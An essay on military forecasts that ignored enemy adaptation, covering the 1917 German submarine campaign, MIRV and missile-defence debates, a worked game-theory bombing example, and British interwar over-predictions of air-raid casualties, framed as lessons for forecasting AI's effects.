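# Forecasts of new weapons that assumed the enemy would not adapt, and what they mean for forecasting AI

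## What it means to assume an opponent will not adapt

Governments, armed forces and arms makers forecast what new weapons will do so they can decide what to buy, how to protect their own people and, now and then, whether to start a war. A common error is to calculate what a weapon would do to an enemy who carried on exactly as before. Naval planners made this error about submarines in the First World War, and forecasters between the wars made it about bombers and tanks. People now make similar forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), where rival states, the targets of attacks and public institutions will also respond.

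A static forecast holds the opponent's equipment, tactics and behaviour fixed as they are when the forecast is made. Adaptation is any change that an opponent or an institution makes in response to a new technology. A static forecast can be reasonable, because planners can only study the enemy as it is now, and they need a starting point for judging whether a weapon is worth building. It becomes misleading when planners forget the assumption and treat the result as a prediction of what will happen.

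### Performance and effect

Suppose a company predicts that its new front-door lock will withstand a drill for ten minutes, and that burglaries will fall by half on any street where every house fits one. The claim about the drill is a performance forecast, meaning a prediction of what a technology will be able to do, such as its range, accuracy or cost. A technician can check it with a drill and a stopwatch. The claim about burglaries is an effect forecast, meaning a prediction of what using the technology will change, such as losses, surrender or the balance of power. It depends on the burglars, who may climb through the kitchen window even if the lock performs as promised.

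Performance forecasts also fail, often without an opponent. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on the rail gun, which fires projectiles by electromagnetic force, and cancelled it in 2021. According to Herbert Lin's *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026), the barrels wore out quickly, the gun fired slowly and ships could not supply enough electricity, and no enemy had caused these problems. Lin also quotes David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, describing AI as a technology with the potential to "alter the balance of power in the world". That is an effect forecast, which a benchmark score cannot confirm or refute.

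The American economist Mancur Olson made a similar distinction in the 1960s. He called sinking ships or wrecking factories a tactical success, and counted it as a strategic success only if it reduced the enemy's fighting power. According to a column on the economics site VoxEU, Olson argued that the enemy's adaptation would generally keep tactical success from leading to strategic success.

### How an opponent can reply

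Opponents rarely stop at one reply, but most of what they do falls under six headings.

- Build a technical countermeasure. A countermeasure is a device or tactic meant to reduce the effect of a particular weapon. When American forces brought in jammers against roadside bombs, the bomb makers answered each new jammer with a different trigger within weeks, according to the security news site The Cipher Brief.
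- Change tactics. In 1917 Britain began to send merchant ships across the Atlantic in convoys, groups of ships under the guard of destroyers and patrol vessels. Broadberry and Vonyó (2025), in *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1*, count 16,693 ships that sailed in convoy up to November 1918, of which submarines torpedoed 0.61 per cent.
- Hide or disperse the targets. After American bombers wrecked the ball-bearing factories around Schweinfurt in 1943, Germany rebuilt the most essential capacity in scattered places.
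- Copy the weapon. The Soviet Union did this with the MIRV, an American invention that lets one missile carry several warheads and strike widely separated targets.
- Attack somewhere else. The British blockade kept the German battle fleet in port, and the Battle of Jutland in May 1916 failed to free it. As Broadberry and Vonyó tell it, the German navy's only realistic option was then to intensify its submarine war on merchant ships.
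- Change war aims. Fear of blockade was a factor in Hitler's plan to seize Soviet farmland and oilfields, according to the VoxEU column. Suing for peace is a change of aims too, and it is the one that prophets of a decisive weapon usually expect.

### Adaptation time

Adaptation time is the time between a weapon's first effective use and an effective reply to it. The Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation, is a stark example. Patt (2024), in *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, told a committee of the US Congress that 70 per cent of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, and that six weeks later, after Russian forces had adjusted their electronic warfare, 6 per cent did. He took the figures from Jack Watling, a researcher on land warfare at a London institute. Confidential Ukrainian assessments, which the Washington Post obtained and the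 Sun Journal also reported, put the final rate below 10 per cent but spread the fall over "a period of months". The two accounts give similar final rates but disagree about how long the fall took. Some of the disagreement may be a matter of definition, since adaptation time depends on how far a weapon must decline before the reply counts as effective.

Suppose that a battery fires 100 of these shells a week and, for simplicity, that its hit rate stays at 70 per cent for six weeks, then drops at once to 6 per cent. A static forecast made on the first day correctly predicts 280 hits in the first four weeks. For the whole year it predicts 3,640, but the battery would get only 696, 420 of them in the first six weeks. The yearly forecast is too high because it applies the first-day hit rate to the weeks after the enemy has adapted.

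Estimates for the war in Ukraine as a whole put adaptation at weeks to a few months. Patt estimated that a new weapon stays at its peak for about two weeks. CEPA, a think tank, reported drone specialist Samuel Bendett's finding that the cycle of new drones and new defences takes two weeks to three months. *The Quick and the Dead*, by Clark, Crone and Patt, describes radio warfare, flight profiles and payloads changing over weeks. These sources are not fully independent, since Patt contributed to two of the three, and both of those argue for faster military software and procurement. The figures also don't apply to every weapon, because some responses take much longer than others. A new radio setting or new software costs little and spreads quickly, but a country that responds by copying a missile has to design, test and build one, and a country that responds by ploughing up pasture to grow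 crops has to wait for the harvest.

Leaders can also persuade themselves that an enemy will take a very long time to adapt, or will never respond. The fallacy of the last move is the mistaken belief that one's own new weapon ends the contest because no effective reply will follow. Lin's main example is the MIRV. American policymakers assumed that no one would match their skill in miniaturisation for a generation, and in 1971 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, called the MIRV the last frontier of American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union soon had its own. Soviet missiles could lift heavier loads than American ones and so carried more warheads each, and each side ended up able to destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own. Lin attributes the fallacy partly to psychology, because people ask "Can I believe this?" about welcome news and "Must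 I believe this?" about unwelcome news.

Static forecasts can just as easily overestimate the enemy. "The opponent" means whoever faces the weapon, and that may be the forecaster's own country, as it was for the British officials who predicted the effects of air raids on London. In April 1917 Admiral John Jellicoe, the head of the Royal Navy, told a visiting American admiral that Germany would win the war unless Britain could stop its shipping losses. Asked for the solution, he replied, "Absolutely none that we can see now," according to the historian Herwig in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*. Broadberry and Vonyó's count of convoys starts a few weeks later, on 10 May, after the prime minister had pushed a sceptical Admiralty into trying them. Jellicoe had underrated what his own side could do. But his forecast was conditional, and at the end of April he wrote that "our present policy is heading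 straight for disaster". Warnings like these can prove false because people act on them, so they should be counted separately from promises of victory.

### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to any forecast of this kind. What did the forecaster predict? What did the forecaster hold fixed? What did the opponent, or anyone else, then change? How much of the error does that change explain? The last question needs the most care because answering it requires guessing what would have happened if the opponent had done nothing. If the forecast would have failed anyway, adaptation does not explain the failure, however much the opponent adapted. The German submarine campaign of 1917 is a good test case, partly because the answers are not clear-cut.

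In December 1916 Admiral Holtzendorff, who led the German naval staff, urged the army command to accept unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking merchant ships without warning, including neutral ones (Holtzendorff, 1916). He estimated that about 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain. He expected submarines to sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million tons in five months, and fear to keep away at least two fifths of the neutral shipping, some 1.2 million tons. He concluded that Britain would lose 4.2 million tons, or 39 per cent, and would have to sue for peace within the five months, before the harvest of August 1917. His effect forecast, that Britain would sue for peace, followed from his performance forecast of lost tonnage only if he was right about how the British would behave.

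Most of Holtzendorff's fixed assumptions were part of that view. He expected the British to attempt rationing but wrote that they lacked the authority and discipline for it. Herwig shows that his experts assumed wheat had no substitutes. They dismissed convoys as slow, likely to clog the ports and attractive targets for submarines. The calculation also left out new ships. But Holtzendorff did consider some responses. He allowed for war with the United States and judged that American ships, troops and money would do too little to change the outcome. He also insisted that the sinkings begin as soon as Germany announced them, so that Britain and the neutral countries would have no time to prepare.

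Britain changed a great deal. In February 1917 the government set out to cut imports by 500,000 tons a month, and imports for the year fell from 44.3 million tons to 37.3 million. Buyers shifted their orders from distant suppliers to North America, so each ship made more voyages. Special battalions unloaded cargoes faster. Millers mixed other flours into wheat flour, and farmers ploughed up pasture under government orders. Ministers came to control the buying and selling of 85 per cent of the country's food. Sinkings peaked at 881,000 tons in April and fell below 300,000 by September. Broadberry and Vonyó find that average food consumption never fell below the 3,300 calories a day that a working man required.

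Adaptation explains only part of the failure. The submarines sank about as much shipping as Holtzendorff had forecast. Herwig gives averages of 629,862 tons a month for the first four months and 506,069 for the next two. Convoys were not in full operation until the summer, formal rationing had barely started, and the bumper harvests came in 1918, so none of these can explain why Britain was still fighting on 1 August 1917. Import cuts and better use of ships can explain some of it, but the rest seems to come from errors about conditions in 1916. Holtzendorff's experts treated that year's American wheat crop of 640 million bushels as normal, when the three crops before it had each been about 900 million. They missed a large stock left over from 1915. They also counted total shipping and overlooked that four ships could carry a day's grain for the whole country.

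Olson attributed much of the campaign's failure to British substitution. Herwig attributes more of it to Germany's misreading of the figures, and adds that Germany had too few boats, with only about 32 on patrol at a time. The shortage does not explain this forecast's failure well, since the available boats met their target. On the evidence, adaptation explains most of why the campaign failed by 1918 and a smaller part of why the August prediction failed, though no one can quantify the shares.

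Some of the danger was visible in advance. The Spectator (1917) reported a secret memorandum of February 1916 in which Karl Helfferich, a senior German minister, warned that submarine attacks would probably bring America into the war, and that the reaction might hurt Germany more than the campaign could hurt Britain. The United States entered the war in April 1917.

### Why famous failures mislead

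Historians return to Holtzendorff because his forecast was precise and badly wrong. Cases like his show forecasters repeatedly ignoring the enemy's reply, but they don't show how often such forecasts fail, because few people write about the ones that came true. Lin observes that over-optimism is easiest to recognise in retrospect. In *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future*, Regens, Uttley and Vandepeer look back over a century of warfare and conclude that new weapons have tended to disrupt the existing order for a time but have seldom transformed it. They suspect that planners underestimate an opponent's ability to recover. They may well be right, but they chose examples instead of counting cases, and other examples point the other way. Olson himself allowed that substitution has limits, and gave the example of the German synthetic oil plants, which Allied bombers hit repeatedly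 in 1944 until Germany could no longer make as much fuel as it used.

The sample is biased in other ways too. Lin notes that weapons that disappoint early tend to be forgotten. Some of the worst forecasts underrated a technology. In 1977, for example, American government auditors criticised the plan for the GPS satellite navigation system because its future users had not formally established that they needed it. Measuring the real rate of failure would require a set of forecasts collected before the outcomes were known and then scored in full.

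## Theory: why a weapon's effect depends on the reply

Theorists of war have tried to explain why calculations go wrong when they assume the enemy will not adapt. Their explanation also lets us predict the direction of the errors.

### An enemy who reacts

In the 1820s, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz criticized writers who tried to reduce war to arithmetic. Some of them explained victory by superior numbers at the right place and time, others by the supply of food, and one by the angle between an army and its base. Clausewitz objected in *On War* that such writers "only pay regard to activity on one side", although each side in a war constantly acts on the other. He accepted treating everything except numbers as equal in order to learn about numbers, but thought it was a mistake to turn the result into a law. Planners make the same mistake when they treat a static forecast, which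 assumes the enemy won't adapt, as a prediction of what will happen.

Clausewitz also thought that theorists would have the least trouble with the parts of war where results were physical, and the most where results became "motives which influence the will". He therefore expected rules for fighting a battle to be easier to find than rules for using a battle to win a war. Performance forecasts mostly concern physical facts, such as how far a shell will fly. Effect forecasts usually end with a claim about what people will decide to do, and those people are trying to defeat the forecaster's side.

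The American strategist Edward Luttwak built a general theory on this foundation in a 1987 book. In a lecture at Yale, Luttwak (1989), in *Strategy*, acknowledged that he took its central idea from Clausewitz, who held that every action in a conflict passes a culminating point and then turns into its opposite. Clausewitz had in mind an army that advances farther than it can support itself. Luttwak extended the idea to every level of conflict, from a single weapon to the rise of an empire. In a talk to the Carnegie Council, Luttwak (2002), in *Strategy*, contrasted war with business. A company with a good product can go on selling more of it, he argued, but a commander who keeps winning in the same way will eventually collapse, because "your very victory evokes reactions". Neutral countries become afraid, and the defeated find allies.

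In the same talk Luttwak imagined an antitank weapon that no countermeasure could defeat. He predicted that the result would be "no more tanks", since armies would stop using them, whereas a static forecast would have been many wrecked tanks. He also defined surprise as the time when the other side is not reacting, so by that definition a surprise lasts as long as the other side takes to adapt.

Luttwak's large example at Yale was nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s the American armed forces were reorganising around them so thoroughly that the navy's Skyhawk attack aircraft at first had no self-sealing fuel tanks, because its designers expected it to fly only one mission, a nuclear one. The army planned to give battalion commanders a nuclear launcher with a range of a mile and a quarter. Forecasters expected ten, twenty or even fifty countries to have nuclear weapons before the end of the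 century. Thirty years later only a handful had joined the original three, the armed forces had gone back to training mainly for non-nuclear war, and strategic nuclear forces took a fifth or less of the nuclear powers' military spending. Luttwak called the late 1950s the culminating point. The reversal happened, but it supports his theory only weakly, because he points to no countermeasure that made the weapons less useful, and a theorist can find a culminating point in almost anything that rises and then declines.

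### A small game

Luttwak's favourite illustration was a general who must choose between a good road and a bad one. The good road is faster, so the defender blocks it, and the bad road may then be the better choice. Steven Postrel, who taught business strategy, reviewed Luttwak's 1987 book in *Reason* magazine ("The Paradoxes of War") and complained that Luttwak had stopped his analysis too early. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, can show where such reversals settle.

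In a made-up air campaign, the attacker can bomb by day or by night, and the defender can prepare for one or the other. Each figure is the share of bombs that gets through.

| | Day defences | Night defences |
|---|---|---|
| Day bombing | 20% | 80% |
| Night bombing | 50% | 30% |

Suppose a forecaster sees that the enemy has only night defences. Against these, 80 per cent of bombers get through by day and 30 per cent by night, so the forecaster recommends day bombing and predicts that 80 per cent will get through. The prediction is correct for the first raids, but then the enemy switches to day defences and the figure falls to 20 per cent.

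A critic who had predicted 20 per cent from the start would also have been wrong, because that forecast leaves out the attacker's response, just as the optimist's left out the defender's. The attacker does better against day defences by bombing at night, when 50 per cent of the bombs get through. If the defender then switches back to night defences, the figure falls to 30 per cent, and when the attacker returns to daylight, it rises to 80 per cent again.

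The attacker can break this cycle by mixing the two kinds of raid. Suppose one raid in four, chosen at random, goes by day, so the defender cannot predict which ones will.

- Against day defences, the share that gets through is ¼ × 20 + ¾ × 50 = 5 + 37.5 = 42.5 per cent.
- Against night defences, it is ¼ × 80 + ¾ × 30 = 20 + 22.5 = 42.5 per cent.

If the attacker sends a quarter of the raids by day, it gets 42.5 per cent on average whichever defences the defender chooses. No other mix guarantees as much. If half the raids went by day, the defender would choose day defences and hold the attacker to 35 per cent. If all of them went by night, the defender would choose night defences and hold the attacker to 30 per cent. In general, if a share *p* of the raids goes by day, the attacker gets 50 − 30*p* per cent against day defences and 30 + 50*p* per cent against night defences. The first figure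 falls as *p* rises and the second grows, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at *p* = ¼.

The defender can make the same calculation and prepare for day raids five times in eight, again at random, which holds both kinds of bombing to 42.5 per cent. Neither side can then gain by changing its mix, even if it learns the other's. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, and it is the resting point that Postrel wanted.

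The forecast of 80 per cent was nearly twice what the attacker could guarantee. When one side's gain is the other's loss, the best weapon against today's enemy does at least as well as the best mix of weapons does against an enemy who can adapt. A forecaster who picks the weapon that looks best today and expects today's results to continue will therefore never predict less than the guaranteed figure, and will usually predict more. For the same reason, people overestimate what an enemy's best weapon would do to them.

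Real commanders don't know the percentages in such a table, and a new radar or aircraft changes them or adds a row. Wars are also not zero-sum, since both sides may want to avoid some outcomes. The game explains why a static forecast tends to exaggerate a weapon's effect, but only evidence from actual wars can show by how much.

### The fallacy of the last move

In 1969 Americans were debating Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system that would use nuclear-armed interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles. One opponent was Herbert York, a physicist who had been the first director of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory and had later run research at the Pentagon. Supporters of Safeguard said that a purely defensive system could not speed up the arms race. York (1969, *York Testifies on ABM*) told a committee of the House of Representatives in June that this belief rested on an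 error he named the "Fallacy of the Last Move". Building the defence would indeed have no effect on the arms race if it were the last thing anybody ever did.

York expected both sides to respond because both would plan for the worst. Neither side's analysts would know whether Safeguard worked. The Soviet Union would have to assume that it did and add weapons to get past it, while the United States would have to assume that it did not and look for another way to protect its missiles.

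Lin traces the phrase to York's article *Military Technology and National Security*, published in Scientific American that August, but York had used it in testimony to Congress two months earlier. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Lin gives three kinds of reason why planners commit the fallacy, and double standards of proof are only part of the first.

One psychological reason forecasters overlook the enemy's reply is limited attention. People judge from the information in front of them, so a briefing about a new interceptor covers the tests it passed and leaves out the decoys that nobody has tried against it. People also want a firm answer and hold on to the first one they find. Weapons programmes seldom start without a good early result, so that first answer is usually favourable. The belief that a new weapon will be the last move, with no reply from the enemy, is especially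 attractive because it spares planners from thinking through a long series of replies.

In Lin's account, American military culture adds to this. Officers learn never to accept defeat, and the usual story of the Second World War credits radar and the atomic bomb with a large part of the victory. Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, said missile defence was so desirable that its builders would solve any problems. Reagan's programme spent tens of billions of dollars and never put a defensive weapon into service.

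The last reasons are organisational. A programme manager whose project is competing for money has little to gain by describing its weaknesses. Outsiders cannot tell whether a confident manager believes the forecast or is protecting a budget. York had made a similar point about the ABM. In 1959 the defence secretary assigned it to the army as its only large, sophisticated missile programme, and for years afterwards the careers of many able people depended on it.

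Lin's account is plausible, but most of it explains optimism in general and would apply equally well to the rail gun, which failed without any enemy countering it. The organisational reasons seem to explain more of the American case than the psychological ones do, because the planners were not optimistic about everything. They expected the worst of Soviet weapons and the best of their own, and both expectations helped to win money for new projects. The enemy's reply was not hard to imagine either. By 1958, according to York, a Pentagon committee had listed decoys, clouds of metal strips to confuse radar, and multiple warheads as ways to defeat a missile defence. In 1961 the army's research director nevertheless told Congress that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of the proposed system.

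### What a reply costs

An opponent is more likely to reply if replying is cheap. The cost-exchange ratio measures this as the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker can add a warhead to an existing missile for $10 million. The defender fires two interceptors at each warhead, and each interceptor costs $15 million. The defender must therefore spend $3 for every $1 the attacker spends, or $3 billion to counter 100 warheads that cost $1 billion.

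Now the attacker adds nine decoys to each warhead, at $1 million apiece, and the defender's radar cannot tell them apart from the warhead. The attacker spends $19 million per warhead, while the defender has to shoot at ten objects and spends $300 million, a ratio of almost sixteen to one. If the defender then builds a radar that can recognise decoys, the cost of interceptors drops back to $30 million and the ratio to about 1.6 to one, not counting the price of the radar. The ratio therefore depends on the replies available when someone calculates it, and an analyst who treats today's ratio as permanent is making a static forecast.

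A country with a bad cost ratio can still win. If its budget is five times its rival's, it can afford to spend three dollars for every dollar the rival spends. The value of the target also matters, because spending $30 million to stop a $10 million warhead is worthwhile if the warhead would have destroyed a city.

American officials made comparisons of this kind in the 1960s. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi 2010) recounts how the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, repeatedly refused the army's requests to deploy a missile defence, partly because studies of nuclear war found that civil defence and missiles better able to penetrate Soviet defences would save more American lives per dollar. He also feared that a system built too early would become obsolete and that deployment would feed an arms race. President Johnson overruled him in 1967, partly because Johnson feared that Republicans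 would accuse him in the 1968 election of leaving an "ABM gap".

### Missile defence and multiple warheads

York returned to Congress in April 1970 and described the history of one such exchange. Soviet leaders had boasted in 1962 that they had solved the problem of missile defence, and by 1965 they had made enough progress to alarm Washington. According to *Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control, under Senate Foreign Relations* (York, 1970), the United States then decided to deploy MIRVs, missiles with several separately aimed warheads, as the one certain way to get through Soviet defences.

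The Soviet Union ended up with about 70 interceptors, all around Moscow. York calculated that the American response would add about 5,000 warheads to those already aimed at the Soviet Union. If every interceptor worked perfectly, which he doubted, they would stop 70 of the additional 5,000, or 1.4 per cent. He ranked the Moscow system among history's "most counter-productive" moves. The American reply was far larger than 70 interceptors required because its planners were preparing for the nationwide defence that the Soviet Union might build later.

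By 1970 the Soviet Union was testing a large missile, the SS-9, with three warheads of five megatons each. American officials said such weapons could destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos, and used this threat to justify Safeguard. York described the sequence as a full turn of a spiral, from a Soviet defence to American multiple warheads, to Soviet multiple warheads, to an American defence.

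Supporters of the American programme replied that its warheads were too small to threaten Soviet silos and were meant only to get past defences. York calculated that, against a hardened silo, making a warhead three times as accurate makes up for a twenty-five-fold cut in its explosive power, and making it 4.6 times as accurate makes up for a hundredfold cut. (The gain is roughly the cube of the improvement in accuracy, and 3 × 3 × 3 is 27.) Missile accuracy relative to range had improved about 400-fold since the German V-2 of 1944. Whatever the warheads' stated purpose, a cautious Soviet planner had to assume that accuracy would soon improve by another factor of two or four, enough for even the smallest American warheads to destroy silos.

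York also warned of what he called a ratchet effect. If the United States built a defence against only 50 to 100 Chinese missiles, China could aim all of them at one small area. Every area would therefore need its own interceptors, and the total could run to many thousands. Soviet planners would then count the interceptors and demand a much larger number of warheads, even though the defence was not meant to stop Soviet missiles.

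Historians have disputed the first link in York's chain. *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study from the 1980s, quotes two Pentagon officials who told Congress that multiple warheads did not begin as a reply to Moscow's defences. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, said that planners in 1961 and 1962 found more targets than they had Minuteman missiles, and divided each missile's load to cover them. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, said that the government was paying for the work before it knew of the Moscow system. Laird was defending an American missile defence at the time, so he had reason to deny that defences provoke more warheads. His point about dates is also less convincing because York told the House that Americans were already worrying about a possible Soviet defence in 1960.

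The case study nevertheless has strong evidence that several motives were at work. McNamara used the prospect of a Soviet defence to argue for multiple warheads, but he also wanted them as an alternative to the extra missiles his generals were demanding. A 1972 treaty between the Soviet and American governments limited missile defences and largely removed the original justification, but the United States kept its multiple warheads. York himself came to agree, concluding in 1972 that several of the arguments for deployment would have been enough on their own and that the missiles would have arrived at about the same date anyway. The interceptors around Moscow helped to prompt the 5,000 warheads, but the evidence does not show that the United States built the warheads only because of them.

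The last link is weak too. Safeguard became fully operational in September 1975, the year the Soviet Union deployed its first land-based MIRVs. Congress voted to close it almost at once, and it was out of service by February 1976, having cost more than $30 billion in 2010 prices. Lin attributes the closure to cost and to doubts that the system could cope with a large attack. York had described the arms race as driven by an "inexorable logic" and expected the two technologies to make arms control nearly impossible. He was partly wrong, because the two governments agreed to stop half of the race in the 1972 treaty.

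Forecasts that AI will undermine nuclear deterrence have the same problem, because a government that fears its missiles are vulnerable can build more, move them or negotiate.

### How fast, how complete and at what price

Clausewitz and Luttwak explain why a reply should be expected, but neither offers a way to calculate when it will come. In the bombing game, the timing can decide which plan is better. Suppose the attacker bombs by day for a whole year. If the defender needs *t* weeks to switch, the attacker gets 80 per cent through for *t* weeks and 20 per cent for the rest. The average exceeds the 42.5 per cent of the best mix whenever *t* is more than 19.5 weeks. Against a defender that slow, a plan built on the static forecast works better, and a commander who waited for an equilibrium would miss the early advantage.

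Officials can misjudge the delay in either direction. The Soviet Union put multiple warheads on its land-based missiles five years after the United States and on its submarines seven years after. Laird and others had thought the American lead would last much longer. But *The Origin of MIRV* reports that American estimates put the first Soviet land-based system in 1971, three or four years too early, and that the Americans then underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would make its warheads accurate. York told the Senate in 1970 that the Soviet Union could develop a true MIRV "soon", but gave no date.

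Replies can also be partial, late or missing. Antulio Echevarria, a historian at the US Army War College, criticised Luttwak's theory in *Preparing for One War and Getting Another?* (2010). He pointed to the German invasion of France in 1940, when the Allies could have attacked supply columns stuck in enormous traffic jams in the Ardennes forest but failed to do so. Success can also lead to more success, as it did for the Soviet Union when Romania changed sides late in the Second World War. Echevarria argues that Luttwak's paradoxes disappear on close examination, since an army that outruns its supplies is suffering the ordinary consequences of bad logistics.

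Echevarria argued mainly against a belief popular in the Pentagon around 2010, that American superiority in conventional war was driving enemies to guerrilla fighting and terrorism. If that were true, he noted, American improvement at guerrilla war would drive them back to conventional war. He found that most of these enemies had used irregular methods well before American superiority became obvious in the Gulf War of 1991, so officials had mistaken an old habit for a response to the United States. Al-Qaeda and the Colombian rebels of the FARC had changed their targets over the years but not their basic way of fighting. Armed groups have traditions and internal quarrels that make change difficult, and governments must consider how their other neighbours would see a new kind of army.

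Some weapons have had no adequate reply at any price. Even when a reply exists, it may cost more than the damage it would prevent. In the bombing game, suppose that switching to day defences costs the defender $300 million, that each bomb that gets through does $1 million of damage, and that the switch stops 60 more bombs in every 100. If the attacker has 400 bombs, the switch prevents only $240 million of damage, so the defender does better to keep the night defences, and the static forecast of 80 per cent holds for the whole campaign. If the attacker has 1,000 bombs, the switch prevents $600 million of damage and is worth making. The defender breaks even at 500 bombs. A weapon can therefore perform as forecast while its owner uses it sparingly and fail once its owner relies on it, because only the larger campaign makes the reply worth paying for.

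Forecasters also disagree about how much of a reply anyone can foresee. Echevarria thought the likely reactions to a great success were "remarkably predictable", because states put their own interests first. York told the House that nobody in 1960 could have predicted the chain of events that led from Soviet talk of defending Moscow to Safeguard, the American plan to defend missile silos, but he thought he could see the outline of what Safeguard would provoke. Both can be right if forecasters predict the kind of reply and leave its form and date open. In 1958 the Pentagon's committee named multiple warheads as one way to beat a missile defence, twelve years before the United States deployed them, without having to guess how many there would be.

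## Extrapolation: British forecasts of air raids, 1922–1939

Theory gives a reason to expect static forecasts to exaggerate a weapon's effect, and the British government's forecasts of air raids let us measure one exaggeration. Between 1922 and 1939, officials estimated how many people an enemy's bombers, in later years Germany's, would kill and injure in British cities. They extrapolated from a few raids in the First World War, multiplying the casualties per ton of bombs by the tonnage they expected in the next war. In *Problems of Social Policy*, a volume of Britain's official war history, Titmuss (1950) used government files to compare the forecasts with the casualties the government counted after the bombers came in 1940.

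### Fifty casualties a ton

German aircraft dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain in the First World War and caused 4,820 casualties, of whom 1,413 died. That is 16 casualties a ton. The rate was much higher in London because people lived closer together. The Air Staff, the senior planners of the Royal Air Force (RAF), estimated 52 casualties a ton for sixteen night raids on London and 121 for two daylight raids. In 1924 they assumed that each ton dropped on any densely populated area would cause 50 casualties, a third of them fatal.

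Very little evidence supported the figure of 50 casualties per ton, as Titmuss's chapter *The Expected Consequences* shows, though it looks moderate beside 121. The Air Staff divided the 1,088 casualties from the night raids by 21 tons of bombs. The official history of the air war gives about 24.5 tons, which lowers the ratio to about 45. Britain's own anti-aircraft shells had caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush into an East End shelter had caused another 28. Without those, the ratio is 38. Two raids accounted for more than 40 per cent of the total. In one disaster, 38 people died and 85 were injured while sheltering in the basement of a printing works in Long Acre (Jones 2015, *Air-raid casualties in the First World War*).

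The planners then treated the ratio as constant. If thousands of tons fell on London every few days, people would leave, die or go to hospitals outside the city, and each new ton would fall on fewer people. Planners who multiplied every ton by 50 were assuming that Londoners would stay where they were. Few people were in a position to object, because by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the number came from.

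In 1938 the Home Office, which ran civil defence, replaced the earlier estimate of casualties per ton of bombs with a higher one. In March of that year, during the Spanish Civil War, 42 tons of bombs dropped on Barcelona had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties, or about 72 a ton. Officials divided the casualties equally into dead, seriously injured and slightly injured, although the reports did not support an equal split. About six months later they received figures for nearly the whole war in Barcelona, where 730 tons had caused only 17.2 casualties a ton. That was close to the rate British cities would soon experience. Titmuss could not establish whether the lower figure reached all the departments that needed it.

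### From 75 tons a day to 700

The expected weight of bombs rose much faster than the casualty ratio. German aircraft dropped three tons of bombs on London in the worst raid of the First World War. Titmuss's chapter *The Expected Attack* gives the later estimates.

| Year of forecast | Expected weight of bombs |
|---|---|
| 1922 | 75 tons a day for an indefinite period |
| 1924 | 100 tons in the first 24 hours, 75 in the next 24, then 50 a day |
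| 1934 | up to 150 tons a day by 1942 |
| 1937 | 644 tons a day by April 1939, and possibly 3,500 in the first 24 hours |
| 1939 | 700 tons a day for the first fortnight |

The Air Staff reached the figure of 644 tons by first estimating that Germany would have 1,710 bombers by April 1939, able to carry 2,250 tons a day between them. They assumed that a third would attack France, which left 1,500 tons for Britain. They then subtracted 856 tons for British fighters and guns, counterattacks, bad weather, forced landings and other losses. The forecast therefore allowed for British resistance, and these deductions removed more than half of the tonnage meant for Britain.

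The casualty forecasts multiplied the tonnage of bombs by the number of casualties per ton. In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated planning for war, considered how much compensation the state might owe to injured civilians and bereaved families. It assumed a 60-day attack that would kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000. At 50 casualties a ton, those 1.8 million casualties would require 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day, close to the Air Staff's figure of 644.

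The planners had reason to be gloomy, because their job was to prepare for the worst, and they knew the numbers were speculative. But the qualifications were lost as the estimates passed from one department to another. The Ministry of Health, which had to find the hospital beds, was in no position to challenge the Air Staff's calculations.

### Beds, coffins and panic

The Ministry calculated that it would need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, depending on how long patients stayed. It could not provide that many, and in 1939 the government set a target of 300,000. The Home Office worked out that coffins would take 20 million square feet of timber a month, and it considered mass burials and burning bodies in lime. In April 1939 the Ministry sent a million burial forms to local authorities.

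Officials worried even more about panic. A government committee concluded in 1924 that bombing would harm morale out of all proportion to the physical damage it did. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons in 1934 that three or four million people would flee London into open country. Before the war, the authorities discussed using 17,000 soldiers and 20,000 reserve policemen to control the crowds. In 1938 a group of eminent psychiatrists warned that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the official figures, that meant three to four million cases in six months.

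These forecasts of panic relied on even weaker evidence than the forecasts of deaths. Many of the psychiatrists reasoned from soldiers who had broken down in the First World War, and assumed that civilians, without uniforms or discipline, would do worse. In 1917 and 1918 as many as 300,000 Londoners had sheltered in Underground stations. Officials took this as a sign of weak nerves, though it was also a sensible way to avoid bombs. Jones quotes a west London woman who wrote to her brother in October 1917, "I have got past the stage of being nervous." In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona told the Ministry that the civil war had brought no marked increase in serious mental illness.

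### What happened

The main German attack, known as the Blitz, lasted from September 1940 to May 1941. Over the whole war, enemy action killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain, seriously injured 86,000 and slightly injured 149,000. The forecasters had also counted slight injuries, so the total to compare with their forecast is 295,000 casualties over more than five years. They had forecast six times that number in 60 days.

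The difference in intensity was greater still. A newspaper report of December 1940, *Battle for London*, gives 23,700 Londoners killed or taken to hospital in the first seven weeks, about 480 a day. If half the injured in the 1937 forecast were serious cases, the forecast implied 20,000 killed or seriously injured a day, about 40 times as many. *The expected holocaust* (2008), a post on the historian Brett Holman's blog Airminded, puts the gap between the predicted attack and the worst month of the Blitz at about a hundredfold, using the Home Office's higher casualty ratio and the 3,500 tons expected on the first day. Even the 1924 forecast of 100 tons on the first day implied 5,000 casualties, more than in the worst 24 hours of the war.

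Hospitals had far more beds than they needed for raid victims. *Hospitals in Demand*, a later chapter of the official history, reports that the number of casualties in hospital never rose above 7,380 in September 1940, the worst month of continuous bombing. From October to March, at least 70,000 beds reserved for casualties stood empty.

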